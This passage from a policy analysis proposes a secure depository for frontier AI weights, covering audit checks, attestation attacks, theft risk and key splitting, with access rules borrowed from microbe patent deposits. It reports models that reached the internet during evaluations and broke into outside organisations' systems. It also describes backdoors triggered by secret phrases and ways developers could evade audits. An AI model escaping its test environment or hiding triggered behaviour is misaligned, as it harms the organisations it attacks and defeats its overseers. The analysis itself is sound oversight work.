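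*API-TAIL* (2026) tests for this using only the text of the answers and a local copy of the model, which is exactly what a depository would have. The local copy first measures how surprising each answer is, meaning how low a probability the model gives to its tokens, and compares this with what the model would expect of its own answers:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

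Honest services use different settings, such as a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. These settings tend to shift all the scores together. The test finds the temperature that best centres the scores of the whole batch, and counts the answers that still score above 3. It raises an alarm if there are more of these than an honest service would produce.

On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. A check with 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one chip. The detection rate depended heavily on the substitute. The figures below are for Qwen3.8-27B, a Chinese model, with services on their default settings.

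| Substitute | Caught when it answers 10% of requests | Caught at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a differently built relative | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, run by an outside company | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, run by its developer | 0% | 7% |

The last row is the most worrying for an audit, because a developer that wanted to deposit a more presentable model could well choose the previous version, and would run its own service. With fixed settings and answers limited to 30 tokens, the test caught this substitute more often, 42% of the time at a 10% share and 71% with 400 requests. But these changes made the test worse against three of the other four substitutes, and the rate for the previous version run by an outside company fell from 69% to 33%, so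 an auditor should run the test both ways. Comparing text is a good way to expose a different model but is unreliable against a closely related one, for which the auditor needs probabilities, a shared seed or a visit.

### How many checks are enough

Suppose the service sends a share *p* of its traffic to another model, and any check that reaches that model exposes it. As with the missing blocks in proof of retention, *n* independent checks all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of catching the substitution is

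1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

Real checks are rarely so decisive. If a check that reaches the other model exposes it only with probability *d*, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ

With *d* = 30%, the same 300 checks catch the substitution only about 59% of the time. The table shows roughly how many checks it takes to reach 95%.

| Share of traffic sent elsewhere | Every check decisive | 30% of checks decisive |
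|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,985 |

False alarms increase the number of checks needed. If 1% of honest answers also look suspicious, 300 checks of an honest service will produce about three alarms, so the auditor cannot treat a single alarm as proof. If the auditor acts only on seven or more alarms, it will wrongly flag an honest service about 3% of the time. But a service that sends 1% of its traffic elsewhere would produce only about six alarms on average, even if every substituted answer looked suspicious, so the auditor would catch it only about 39% of the time. Getting back to 95% would take roughly 1,700 checks. These would cost less than $2 at the prices in *API-TAIL*, so the number of checks is not much of an obstacle.

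The assumption that checks are a random sample of the traffic is harder to satisfy. If the developer gives a different model only to one government or one large customer, an auditor with an ordinary account will never reach that model, however many requests the auditor sends. The auditor would need that customer's help. The customer could hand over some of its conversations, with the settings used to generate them, and the depository could test whether the deposited model was likely to have written them.

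### Re-running parts of the training

Comparing answers does not show whether the training records are true. An auditor could check them by repeating the training, but that would cost as much as the original run. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to repeat only small, randomly chosen parts of the training.

Their system divides training into blocks. A neural network consists of layers, each passing its results to the next, and training proceeds in steps. One block covers a few neighbouring layers over a few consecutive steps. The company doing the training records the state at the edges of each block and hands over hashes of these records. The client then picks blocks to check, and for each one a trusted execution environment does the following:

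1. It loads the recorded weights, and the running averages that guide their adjustment, and checks both against the hashes.
2. It loads the recorded input and output of the block for one training step and checks those hashes too.
3. It computes the output from the input and compares the result with the record.
4. It works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change, and compares those numbers with the record.
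5. It updates the weights, compares them with the record, and moves on to the next step.

Rounding prevents an exact match, so the computed output ŷ may differ slightly from the recorded output *y*. The block passes only if

‖ŷ − *y*‖ / ‖*y*‖ ≤ τ

where ‖ ‖ measures the overall size of a list of numbers and τ is the tolerance. Because the output of one block is the input of the next, a false record would also have to fit its neighbours. The chain starts from a model whose hash the company published earlier and from data that the client supplied.

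A loose tolerance could let tampering go undetected. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, planting a backdoor or a false answer required changes to the weights far larger than the rounding errors, even with 16-bit numbers. But when they used the method to check a model's answers, 16-bit rounding errors were sometimes as large as a malicious change, so they recommend at least 32-bit numbers for that purpose.

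Recording made training 11% to 28% slower for a model with 14 billion weights and 18% to 36% slower for one with 8 billion. Larger blocks add less recording overhead but take longer to check, up to about two minutes each. The records for 2,048 training examples took up 131 to 304 GB. At that rate, a million examples would need roughly 64 to 148 TB. The method is therefore practical for fine-tuning, but recording all of a frontier model's original training would take an enormous amount of storage.

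The chance of detection follows the same sampling formula. If a company tampers with 10% of 1,000 blocks and the client checks ten of them, the client finds the tampering about 65% of the time. Skipped training is easy to catch because it affects many blocks. When a company skipped a quarter of the steps, checking 5% of blocks exposed it 87% of the time. Changing a tenth of the weights in a single step may affect only one block, and checking half the blocks would catch that only half the time. The client has to choose which blocks to check after it receives all the hashes, or the company could tamper only with blocks it knew the client wouldn't check.

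In an audit of a frontier developer, the developer would supply the data as well. A successful check would then show that the recorded steps lead from one set of weights to the next, but not that the developer had described its data honestly or that the starting model had no backdoors.

### Proving which model answered

A developer could instead attach a mathematical proof to an answer showing which weights produced it. Zero-knowledge proofs do this without revealing the weights, but they are slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 18 days to prove one 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights.

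*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that accepts a weaker guarantee in return for speed. The developer commits to all the activations behind an answer. The checker picks one unit in the last layer and recomputes its value from the weights and the units that feed into it. The checker then picks one of those units at random and repeats the check, continuing back to the input. If another model produced the answer, the recorded activations should be inconsistent with the promised weights somewhere along the path. The paper compares the method with zkLLM, a zero-knowledge system, on a model with 7 billion weights.

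| | Lightweight proof | Zero-knowledge proof (zkLLM) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce | 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the activations | 388 seconds |
| Size | About 3.4 MB | 183 kB |
| Time to check | 12 milliseconds | 2.4 seconds |
| What the checker learns about the model | Some weights and activations | Nothing beyond the result |
| What it establishes | A substantially different model did not produce the answer | The promised weights produced the answer |

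Anchuri and colleagues also made several hundred attempts to forge activations for a model with 7 billion weights, and none came close to passing, though this does not rule out a more sophisticated attack. The activations of that model, which its developer had fine-tuned for chat, differed clearly from those of the version before fine-tuning. But the formal guarantee covers only models that behave substantially differently, so a smaller change might still go undetected.

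The lightweight proof leaks weights, which would rule it out for most outside checkers. A depository is an unusually suitable checker because it already holds the weights, so the leak would not matter. Zero-knowledge proofs are better for occasional questions from people who must not see the model. Scaramuzza and colleagues similarly found that full zero-knowledge auditing is appropriate for audits on demand, while sampling methods that need less computation are better suited to a continuous stream of answers.

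### What secure hardware can prove

A trusted execution environment is a faster way to connect an answer to a set of weights. When the environment starts, the processor hashes the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer, producing a signed statement called an attestation. Anyone can check the signature and compare the hash with that of a program they have inspected. If the program also hashes the weights as it loads them and signs each answer, a customer can confirm that the answer came from the deposited model. *Attestable Audits* uses the same mechanism to run tests on a model.

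An attestation shows that a genuine chip loaded a particular program, not that the program is free of mistakes or that the model is safe. It is also reliable only if the chip's key stays secret, and in 2025 researchers published three attacks that used physical access to the machine to undermine that protection.

All three attacks used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used an interposer costing about $50 to redirect the processor to the wrong places in memory, which defeated protections from Intel and AMD. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, only observed the encrypted traffic, and recovered an Intel attestation key because identical data always looked the same when encrypted. TEE.fail, from largely the same team, extended the approach to newer memory with equipment costing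 less than $1,000. It extracted keys from current Intel and AMD systems and used them to undermine attestation for Nvidia's AI chips too.

An attacker with a stolen key can sign a false statement that looks genuine. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to withstand this kind of physical attack. That limit is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's guards but worries about hackers. In an audit, however, the developer may own the building, employ the guards and have a motive to cheat. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme fails if the trusted execution environment does.

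An attestation from the developer's premises is good evidence only if someone other than the developer controls access to the machine. The auditor could install the machine in a sealed cabinet with cameras and inspect it without warning, or keep it at the depository. Without such precautions, an attestation makes cheating harder but should not replace random comparisons of the deposit with the live service.

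### What no test can find

Every check described here applies only to models the auditor knows about. Proof of retention shows that a registered file still exists, and output comparison tests a service the auditor can access. A developer could pass both while running a more capable, unregistered model for its own research.

The FBI's repository had the same limit. According to Federal News Network, the Justice Department said the repository contained a sample from every Ames culture at every laboratory the bureau had identified. Nobody could test a culture from a laboratory the bureau had missed. A regulator looking for undeclared models would have to compare a developer's chips and electricity use with its declared training runs, and protect employees who report an undeclared one.

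Remote checks can also miss a live model that behaves differently from the deposit only when a prompt contains a secret phrase. The auditor will see matching answers until somebody happens to use the phrase. Hashing the weights on a randomly chosen serving machine would expose the difference at once, so a regulator should keep the right to make surprise visits even if the remote checks always pass.

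## Keeping the stored copy secure

The strongest objection to a deposit is that every extra copy gives thieves another target, and nobody can take back stolen weights.

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, listed 38 ways to steal weights, including finding an additional, less secure copy. It counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently. Both leaks seem to have come from outsiders the developer had trusted with a copy. Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted it on a public forum. When a Mistral model leaked in January 2024, the company's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer.

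### What an extra copy adds to the risk

Suppose a thief has a 2% chance each year of stealing the model from the developer and a 1% chance of stealing it from an independent depository. The chance of at least one theft in a year is

1 − (0.98 × 0.99) = 2.98%

Over five years, the chance of theft comes to 14.0% with the deposit and 9.6% without it. These figures are illustrative, because too few thefts are known to estimate the real probabilities.

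The calculation assumes that the two risks are independent. If the developer and the depository share staff, software or suppliers, one break-in may expose both copies. If both install a new remote-management program, and criminals have a 1% chance each year of using it to steal the weights, the five-year risk rises from 14% to about 18%. If the developer already used the program, its 2% would include that risk, and the depository would add less to the total by using it too. But the depository could then fail at the same time as the developer, when investigators are most likely to need its copy.

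The damage from a theft depends on what the model can do. Anthropic describes its most powerful models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. To prevent this, it relies partly on classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. A thief who runs the weights elsewhere can leave the classifiers out. The damage should shrink as public models catch up with the stolen one, so a theft in the first year would probably do the most damage.

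If a theft would do $100 billion of harm, the extra 4.4 percentage points of risk over five years would add $4.4 billion of expected harm. An audit would have to prevent a great deal of harm to justify that, so the risk of theft from a depository has to be much lower than the assumed 1%.

### Security levels for weights

RAND defined five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

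| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of protection for weights | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, encryption where practical | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, with guarded data centres | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, and software that makes copying difficult | 2 |
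| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, with supervision for everyone | 8 |

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the first two security levels but not about the top two. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a developer had to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. A depository can adopt that limit regardless, since it has no product team that needs the model every day.

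*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, puts frontier developers at roughly SL3, so they should be able to stop criminals but not a determined state. Basic security habits were still poor quite recently. The speaker in *Security*, a May 2025 talk, said developers sometimes kept weights on researchers' laptops.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly SL4 across the industry for models that can replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, but the company says it cannot commit to this unilaterally. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments, without matching physical security, to measure how much they slowed its work. It aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. In November it delayed its next frontier model by six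 weeks, and its chief executive said the delay could grow if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

RAND judged that off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a capable and determined state. A sealed deposit avoids that problem by staying offline, but it still needs guards, vetted staff and trustworthy equipment, all of which take years to arrange.

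Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of the detailed rules, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, with advice from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume the attacker is a state operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough against such an attacker without government help, which is another reason to prefer a national laboratory as the depository.

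### Recent breaches

In April 2026 a group of outsiders began using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group used the access of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and guessed the model's online location from leaked information about Anthropic's past practice. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no evidence that the access reached beyond the contractor's environment or affected its own systems. The outsiders reportedly used the model without taking its weights, but a depository would also have contractors whose legitimate access could be misused.

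A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without the weights by training its own model on the first model's answers, which is called distillation. In September 2026, US agencies accused six China-based companies of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Distillation slightly weakens the objection to deposits, because even perfect security for the weights doesn't guarantee that a model's abilities stay secret. But stealing the weights is still worse, since distillation usually produces an imperfect imitation of the model.

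### Encrypting the copy and splitting the key

The best answer to the objection is to make the stored file useless on its own. The depository encrypts it, keeps the drives offline and divides the key among several holders, so that no single person or organisation can open the deposit. This takes five steps:

1. The developer encrypts the package and sends it on a drive by hand, with the key travelling separately.
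2. In an isolated room, the depository decrypts the package, checks its hash and confirms that the model runs.
3. An offline machine creates a new random key, encrypts the package with it and splits the key into five shares.
4. Three of the holders combine their shares to open a small test file encrypted with the same key. Other groups of three repeat the test until every share has worked.
5. Staff destroy the machine's memory and drives, lock the encrypted package in a vault and send the holders home with their shares.

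The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split the key in 1979. Let *k* be the key, written as a number, and choose *a* and *b* at random:

f(*x*) = *k* + *ax* + *bx*²

The five holders receive f(1), f(2), f(3), f(4) and f(5). Any three of these points determine the curve, and its value at *x* = 0 is the key. With only two points, a curve exists for every possible key, so two holders who conspire learn nothing. (In practice the numbers wrap around at a very large prime, as hours do at twelve.)

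If a thief has a 5% chance of getting each share, independently of the others, the chance of getting three or more is

10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.12%

The depository loses the key if three or more shares become unavailable. If each share has a 5% chance of becoming unavailable, the chance of losing the key is the same 0.12%. Other ways of splitting the key reduce one risk but increase the other.

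| Shares needed | Chance that a thief can rebuild the key | Chance that nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring three of five shares to unlock the stored copy is a sensible default. There is a case for requiring four for the most dangerous models, because a holder can report a missing share and get a replacement, but can't tell from looking at a share that someone has copied it.

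These figures depend heavily on the holders' independence from one another. If all five keep their shares on the same brand of device, and there is a 1% chance that a thief knows a flaw in it, the risk rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Similarly, Thiergart and colleagues want two encryption devices from different suppliers to protect network links. Holders should also answer to different authorities. If a regulator, a national laboratory and a ministry each hold a share, their government can open the deposit on its own.

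Stolen shares also accumulate. If the 5% is an annual risk and nobody replaces the shares, a thief has an 8% chance of holding at least three after five years. The holders can prevent this by refreshing their shares every year. They add a new random curve that equals zero at *x* = 0, which changes every share but not the key, and then destroy the old shares. A thief cannot combine an old share with new ones, so the five-year risk falls to about 0.6%.

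A thief needs both the encrypted file and the key. If the chance of stealing the file is 1% a year and the chance of stealing the key is 0.12%, and the two are independent, the chance of getting both is about one in 86,000 a year. At $100 billion of harm per theft, the average cost over five years falls from $4.4 billion to about $6 million. A state determined to steal a particular model would attack the vault and the key holders together, so the real risk is higher, but it should still be far below that of an ordinary online copy.

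### Why the protection ends when the model runs

Somebody must decrypt the weights before the model can run, because methods for computing on encrypted numbers are much too slow for a frontier model. Once three holders have combined their shares of the key, the whole key is in one machine, which will soon contain the decrypted weights too. From then on, one dishonest technician or one flaw in the machine may be enough to expose them, however many people had to agree to open the deposit.

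Trusted execution environments reduce this exposure, but people with physical access have defeated them, as the previous section explained. Thiergart and colleagues want future AI chips to decrypt weights only inside the chip. They note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a separate processor for part of their protection.

Suppose auditors run the model for ten days a year, and that it faces the developer's 2% annual risk on those days. This adds about 0.055 percentage points to the annual risk, nearly fifty times the risk from the sealed file, so almost all the danger comes from opening the deposit. At the same $100 billion of harm, the expected cost of those days is about $270 million over five years. A thief who knew the dates could raise the risk further by concentrating on them.

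The repeated identity checks described in the previous section therefore need careful planning. An auditor can collect answers from the live service all year without the weights, then score them against the deposited model in one short session. The daily tests for changes do not need the weights. Staff can also check the encrypted file for damage at any time, because they can compute its hash without the key.

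The model itself may try to get out while it is running. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude reached the internet during tests involving outside evaluators' environments and broke into the systems of three organisations. An audit room is the same kind of environment. The machine running the model should have no physical connection to an outside network, because a firewall setting is too weak a barrier. The depository also should not count on the operator to raise the alarm. Hugging Face announced an attack on its systems on 16 July, days before OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*).

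### What the critics of key escrow got right

The US government proposed an earlier split-key scheme, the Clipper chip, in 1993. The chip would encrypt telephone calls, and two federal agencies would each keep half of every chip's key. With a court's permission, investigators could obtain both halves and listen to the calls. Few people bought phones with the chip, and the plan soon failed.

In 1997 eleven cryptographers and security researchers, including Harold Abelson and Ronald Rivest, published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. They argued that any escrow system creates a second way to read the data, which the owner doesn't control and the escrow staff could abuse. They also warned that a central store of keys would attract the best attackers, and that nobody knew how to build such a system securely for millions of users. Most of the same researchers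 repeated these warnings in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), adding that many governments would demand the same access.

Intruders have exploited systems built for authorized surveillance. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the wiretapping functions built into Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024, investigators found that Chinese hackers had entered American telephone companies and reached systems that handled court-ordered wiretaps.

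The objection about scale hardly applies to a weights depository, which would hold perhaps a few dozen files and open one or two a year. American officials had wanted keys within two hours, at any time of day, which forces an escrow agent to keep them online or close to it. An audit can wait several days while the people who hold shares of the decryption key travel to the vault, so the shares can always stay offline.

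The objections about a second way in and a central target apply fully to a deposit. A Clipper key would have exposed one user's calls, but the key to a deposit exposes a model that could harm people everywhere. RAND's SL5 rules ban key-retrieval systems. A depository can serve the ban's purpose by giving the deposited copy its own key, so that no share of that key helps anyone open the developer's files. However, any scheme that still works after a holder loses a share is a form of key retrieval, so a strict reading of the ban would allow only a scheme that requires all five shares.

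The store can also end up being opened more often than intended. Once a system for opening it exists, a ministry may want to use it for routine tests, and each request may look reasonable. The law should cap the number of days a deposit can be open each year, and require the regulator to explain publicly why it wants to exceed the cap.

### The smallpox precedent

Smallpox virus is an example of a dangerous material that governments gathered into very few places. In the mid-1970s more than 70 laboratories held the virus. The World Health Organization (WHO), which declared the disease eradicated in 1980, persuaded them to destroy their stocks or hand them over. By 1984 only two authorised repositories remained, in Atlanta and Moscow, and Russia moved its stock to the Vector laboratory in Siberia in 1994. WHO teams inspect both sites about every two years, and a WHO committee has to approve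 research with the live virus.

An accident in Birmingham, England, had given laboratories a strong reason to cooperate. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory, caught the disease and died. WHO inspectors had visited that year and told the head of the laboratory that its facilities fell short of their standards, but they lacked the power to close it and asked for only a few changes in procedure. He told WHO that the amount of work was declining when he was increasing it, and the inspectors relied on his figures although they could have checked them.

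Inspection also missed stocks that nobody had declared. In July 2014, a scientist clearing a cold-storage room at the National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials from the 1950s. Six contained smallpox virus, and the virus in two of them could still grow. They had been there for decades while the United States said its only stock was in Atlanta. WHO inspectors had no reason to search the room because it was not on their list.

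The Soviet Union, one of the two host governments, carried out a more deliberate deception. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons agency, later wrote that the country had produced smallpox by the ton as a weapon in the 1980s. The inspections covered the declared repository but not the weapons plants.

A leftover copy of the weights, such as one on a backup drive or in a temporary file from a test, is the equivalent of a forgotten vial of virus. Staff can make such a copy by accident much more easily than they can mislay a virus, and it takes up no noticeable space. An inspector should therefore start with a list of every storage device that has ever entered the building and account for each one, including those the depository says it destroyed.

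Guarding the known stocks of smallpox virus protects people only while nobody else can make the virus. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by post. Similarly, keeping a deposited model secret does little good once other developers' public models match its capabilities, and the depository can then relax its precautions.

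### One depository or several

If three depositories each hold a copy of the same model, and each copy has a 1% annual risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft in five years, from either a depository or the developer, rises to about 22%. To protect against fire, it is much safer to keep a second copy of the encrypted file in a different city, without any key shares.

It is less obvious whether five developers should share one depository or each use their own. Suppose each depository has a 1% annual chance of a break-in that takes everything it holds.

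| | One depository with five models | Five depositories with one model each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a thief gets at least one model | 1% | 4.9% |
| Chance that a thief gets all five | 1% | Almost zero |
| Average number of models stolen a year | 0.05 | 0.05 |

One depository is better if the first theft would cause most of the harm, which seems likely when the five models have similar abilities. One site can also afford better guards. But it is a more tempting target, so its annual risk of theft might exceed 1%. If each model had its own key, opening one deposit would not expose the other four.

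Within one country or a close alliance, a single depository is probably the better choice. Rival states, however, are unlikely to agree to share one. Smallpox virus stocks ended up in two places for political rather than safety reasons, because neither superpower would give up its stock to the other.

### Minimum controls

A depository that holds a dangerous model should meet at least these conditions, which draw on the measures that RAND and Thiergart et al. recommend.

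| Area | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Staff | Two vetted people present whenever anyone is in the vault; nobody with access to the drives also holds a key share |
| Building | A windowless room with double-door entry, no phones or wireless devices, and alarms that bring guards within 15 minutes, or 5 if the drives are out of their safes |
| Hardware | No network connection to the vault; only tested and signed software on any machine that reads the weights; a physical limit on how fast data can leave the audit room |
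| Logging | A record of every entry, opening and copy that staff cannot alter, with its hash sent to the regulator the same day |
| Outside inspection | Unannounced visits at least once a year, a count of every drive, and a hired team that tries to steal a decoy file |

The limit on outgoing data works because weights are far larger than the answers a model produces. A line that carries 100 kilobits a second can deliver roughly 3,000 tokens of text each second, but leaking a 2 TB model over it would take five years. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits, and some expected them to severely harm legitimate work. That concern is serious for a company serving customers but much less so for an audit room, where analysts can study large activations on site and take out only their results.

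The same limit does little to protect training records. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a person can pass on some valuable techniques in a short conversation or after seeing a screen. The depository should store training code and logs under a separate key and show an auditor only the parts the audit requires.

The software rule will inconvenience auditors. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive programming wherever software can read the weights directly, so an auditor who thought of a new test halfway through an audit would have to wait for approval to run it. The depository should approve a broad set of tools in advance and keep reviewers on call during audits.

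If weights are stolen, the depository must report the theft immediately, since the only remaining defence is to warn the people it might harm. Anthropic's (2026) legislative proposal would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one had yet been harmed. A deposit law should hold the depository to the same standard, require it to report within hours, and penalise managers who delay.

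## Deciding who may use the deposit

A vault keeps out people without permission, but someone has to decide who gets permission. Mistakes in deciding who may obtain pathogens have let a white supremacist buy plague bacteria by post and a university in Baghdad import anthrax. With model weights, giving access to the right person still creates a risk of theft. Under the previous section's assumptions, each day a deposit is open adds about $5.5 million of expected harm. Access should therefore go only to trustworthy people whose work cannot be done another way.

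### Three routes to a sample

Rule 11 of the Budapest regulations gives three routes to a deposited microbe, as WIPO's *General Requirements for Deposit and Furnishing of Samples* explains.

| Who asks | What the collection must receive | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|
| A patent office | A declaration that it is handling an application or patent involving the microbe | Only for that patent procedure |
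| The depositor, or anyone the depositor authorises | The depositor's signed request or authorisation | Whatever the depositor asks for |
| Anyone else with a legal right to a sample | A form on which a patent office certifies that right | Those in the patent law concerned |

A collection's staff check the paperwork and refuse a request that lacks it. They do not judge whether the requester is entitled to a sample, because no collection could know the patent laws of every country. The depositor can authorize the release of a sample to anyone it likes but cannot block a person with a legal right to one. After each release to someone other than the depositor, the collection must promptly tell the depositor who received the sample and when, and enclose a copy of the request. Some depositors waive these notices, and some collections charge them less for storage in return.

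This division of work suits model weights because the staff of a national laboratory know how to guard a file but not how to tell whether an auditor is independent of a developer. The officials who judge independence never need to touch the weights. When a certificate arrives, the depository and the holders of the key shares should check that it is genuine and that it lists the right deposit, people and dates. They should not reopen the decision, because three reluctant key holders could then block an audit that the certifying authority had approved.

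Rule 11 also lets a patent office send the collection a list of deposits that are open to everyone because their patents have issued. The collection then supplies anyone who quotes the number of a listed deposit. Few offices send such lists, so collections often have to find out whether a patent exists. A weights depository should keep no such list and should require a separate certificate each time it opens a deposit.

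An AI regulator that wants to open a deposit should need a judge's approval, because a government might have many other uses for a frontier model. A patent office can certify its own request for a deposited microbe, which does little harm because the office has few other uses for it. In Britain, *The Patents Rules 2007* does not require a government department to promise to keep the microbe to itself if it wants to use the patented invention for the services of the Crown, and an AI law should not copy this exception.

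The depositor's power to authorise anyone is also a poor fit. A developer that wants to help an auditor can do so on its own machines. If it could also send people to the deposit, a friendly auditor might use up the days the law allows the deposit to be open.

### The European expert solution

Under the European Patent Office's *Rule 33 Availability of biological material*, anyone can request a deposited microbe from the day the office publishes the patent application. Publication usually comes well before the grant, so a competitor could obtain the microbe while the inventor is still waiting for a patent.

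The European Patent Office's *Rule 32 Expert solution* lets a patent applicant restrict samples of the deposit to an independent expert whom the requester names, provided the applicant tells the EPO before the office finishes preparing the application for publication. The restriction lasts until the patent is granted or, if the application fails, for 20 years from the filing date.

The expert promises the applicant that they will use the microbe only for experiments and will not pass it to anyone else, including the requester. A competitor can therefore learn what the expert found without receiving the microbe. An audit deposit needs the same separation between the people who want an answer and the people who handle the weights.

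A decision by the European Patent Office (2017) sets out who may serve as an expert. Experts must have enough scientific and practical experience in biotechnology to test the material, and access to the necessary equipment. They must do the work personally as far as possible, though supervised assistants may help, and must refuse any job that would raise justified doubts about their independence. The decision gives conflicts of interest as an example but does not define them, so it is unclear whether past fees from the requester would count.

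### What the 2017 reform removed

Before October 2017, the requester had to name either someone the applicant approved or someone on a list of experts recognised by the president of the European Patent Office. The list began in 1981, and the office's *Recognition of microbiological experts for the purpose of Rule 28 EPC* set the conditions for joining it. Experts had to show relevant experience, declare that they knew of no reason to doubt their independence, and be prepared to work for anyone who asked. An expert who turned down a request had to give the requester and the president the reasons. The president could remove experts who broke the rules.

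The reform dropped both the list and the applicant's approval. According to the European Patent Office (2017), the aim was to make samples easier to obtain through an expert and to give requesters a wider choice. The office had last published the list in 1992, so it was probably of little use by the time of the reform. Anyone who meets the requirements can now serve as the expert, and a signed declaration is enough to establish independence. The office does not have to check the declaration and contacts the requester only if it has serious doubts.

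In Britain, the applicant can still object to a named expert. The 2007 rules allow one month to do so, and the comptroller, who heads the patent office, decides.

A declaration may be adequate for patents because the applicant, who is most likely to suffer from a false one, has a chance to notice. The EPO sends the applicant a copy of the request, and the applicant has good reason to find out whether the expert has links to a competitor. An AI developer would look just as hard for an auditor's links to its rivals, but it has no reason to expose an auditor who is too friendly to it. The public would suffer from a lenient audit but may not know the auditor's name, so the certifying authority itself has to look for ties between the auditor and the developer.

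### Access for everyone, or only for the depositor

US patent law restricts access to deposited material while a patent application is pending but removes nearly all restrictions once the patent is granted. *Accessing Patented Seed or Plant Material from an International Depositary Authority* explains the procedure for seeds and plant tissue. The requester finds the deposit's details in the patent, has the US patent office sign a form, and orders the material. By signing, the office confirms that the invention needed the deposit and that the patent has issued. Nobody has to assess the requester's competence or motives.

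European law also opens deposits to anyone once the patent is granted, but the EU rule in *Deposit, access and re-deposit of a biological material* still requires requesters to promise not to share the material and, normally, to use it only for experiments. US patent owners rely instead on their right to sue anyone who uses the invention without permission. That right would barely protect weights, since a requester could post them online anonymously.

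The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which Norway opened in 2008, is at the other extreme, because only the depositor can withdraw what it deposited. Seed banks around the world send the vault spare copies of their collections in sealed boxes, and they still own the seeds. The first withdrawal came in 2015, when a research centre that had lost access to its seed bank near Aleppo, Syria, took back some of its seeds to rebuild the collection elsewhere.

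This rule works well because Svalbard is a backup. Breeders and researchers normally get seeds from the original bank, which has good reason to retrieve its copies if it loses the originals. An audit deposit is meant for cases where the depositor may not want anyone to look. A developer with the sole right of withdrawal could recover its weights after a fire, but investigators would be no better off than without the deposit.

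### Plague bacteria by post

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a former member of the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC) in Maryland. Harris inspected wells and tanks for a laboratory in Ohio. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Man Arrested Buying Bacteria Through Mail*, his employer said he had used its certification without permission to buy about $300 worth of the bacteria.

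The collection sent three vials. Harris telephoned to ask about the order, and his call made an employee suspicious enough to alert the authorities. He might have succeeded if he had not called, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Renegade microbiologists worry federal agents*.

Investigators found the vials in the glove compartment of Harris's car. The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case* reported that the samples had lost much of their potency, and that prosecutors were shaken to learn that no federal law restricted possession of plague bacteria. They could charge him only with fraud, for saying that the bacteria were for his employer. He pleaded guilty and received 18 months' probation. By February 1998 the Justice Department (1998) was pursuing charges that he had violated his probation.

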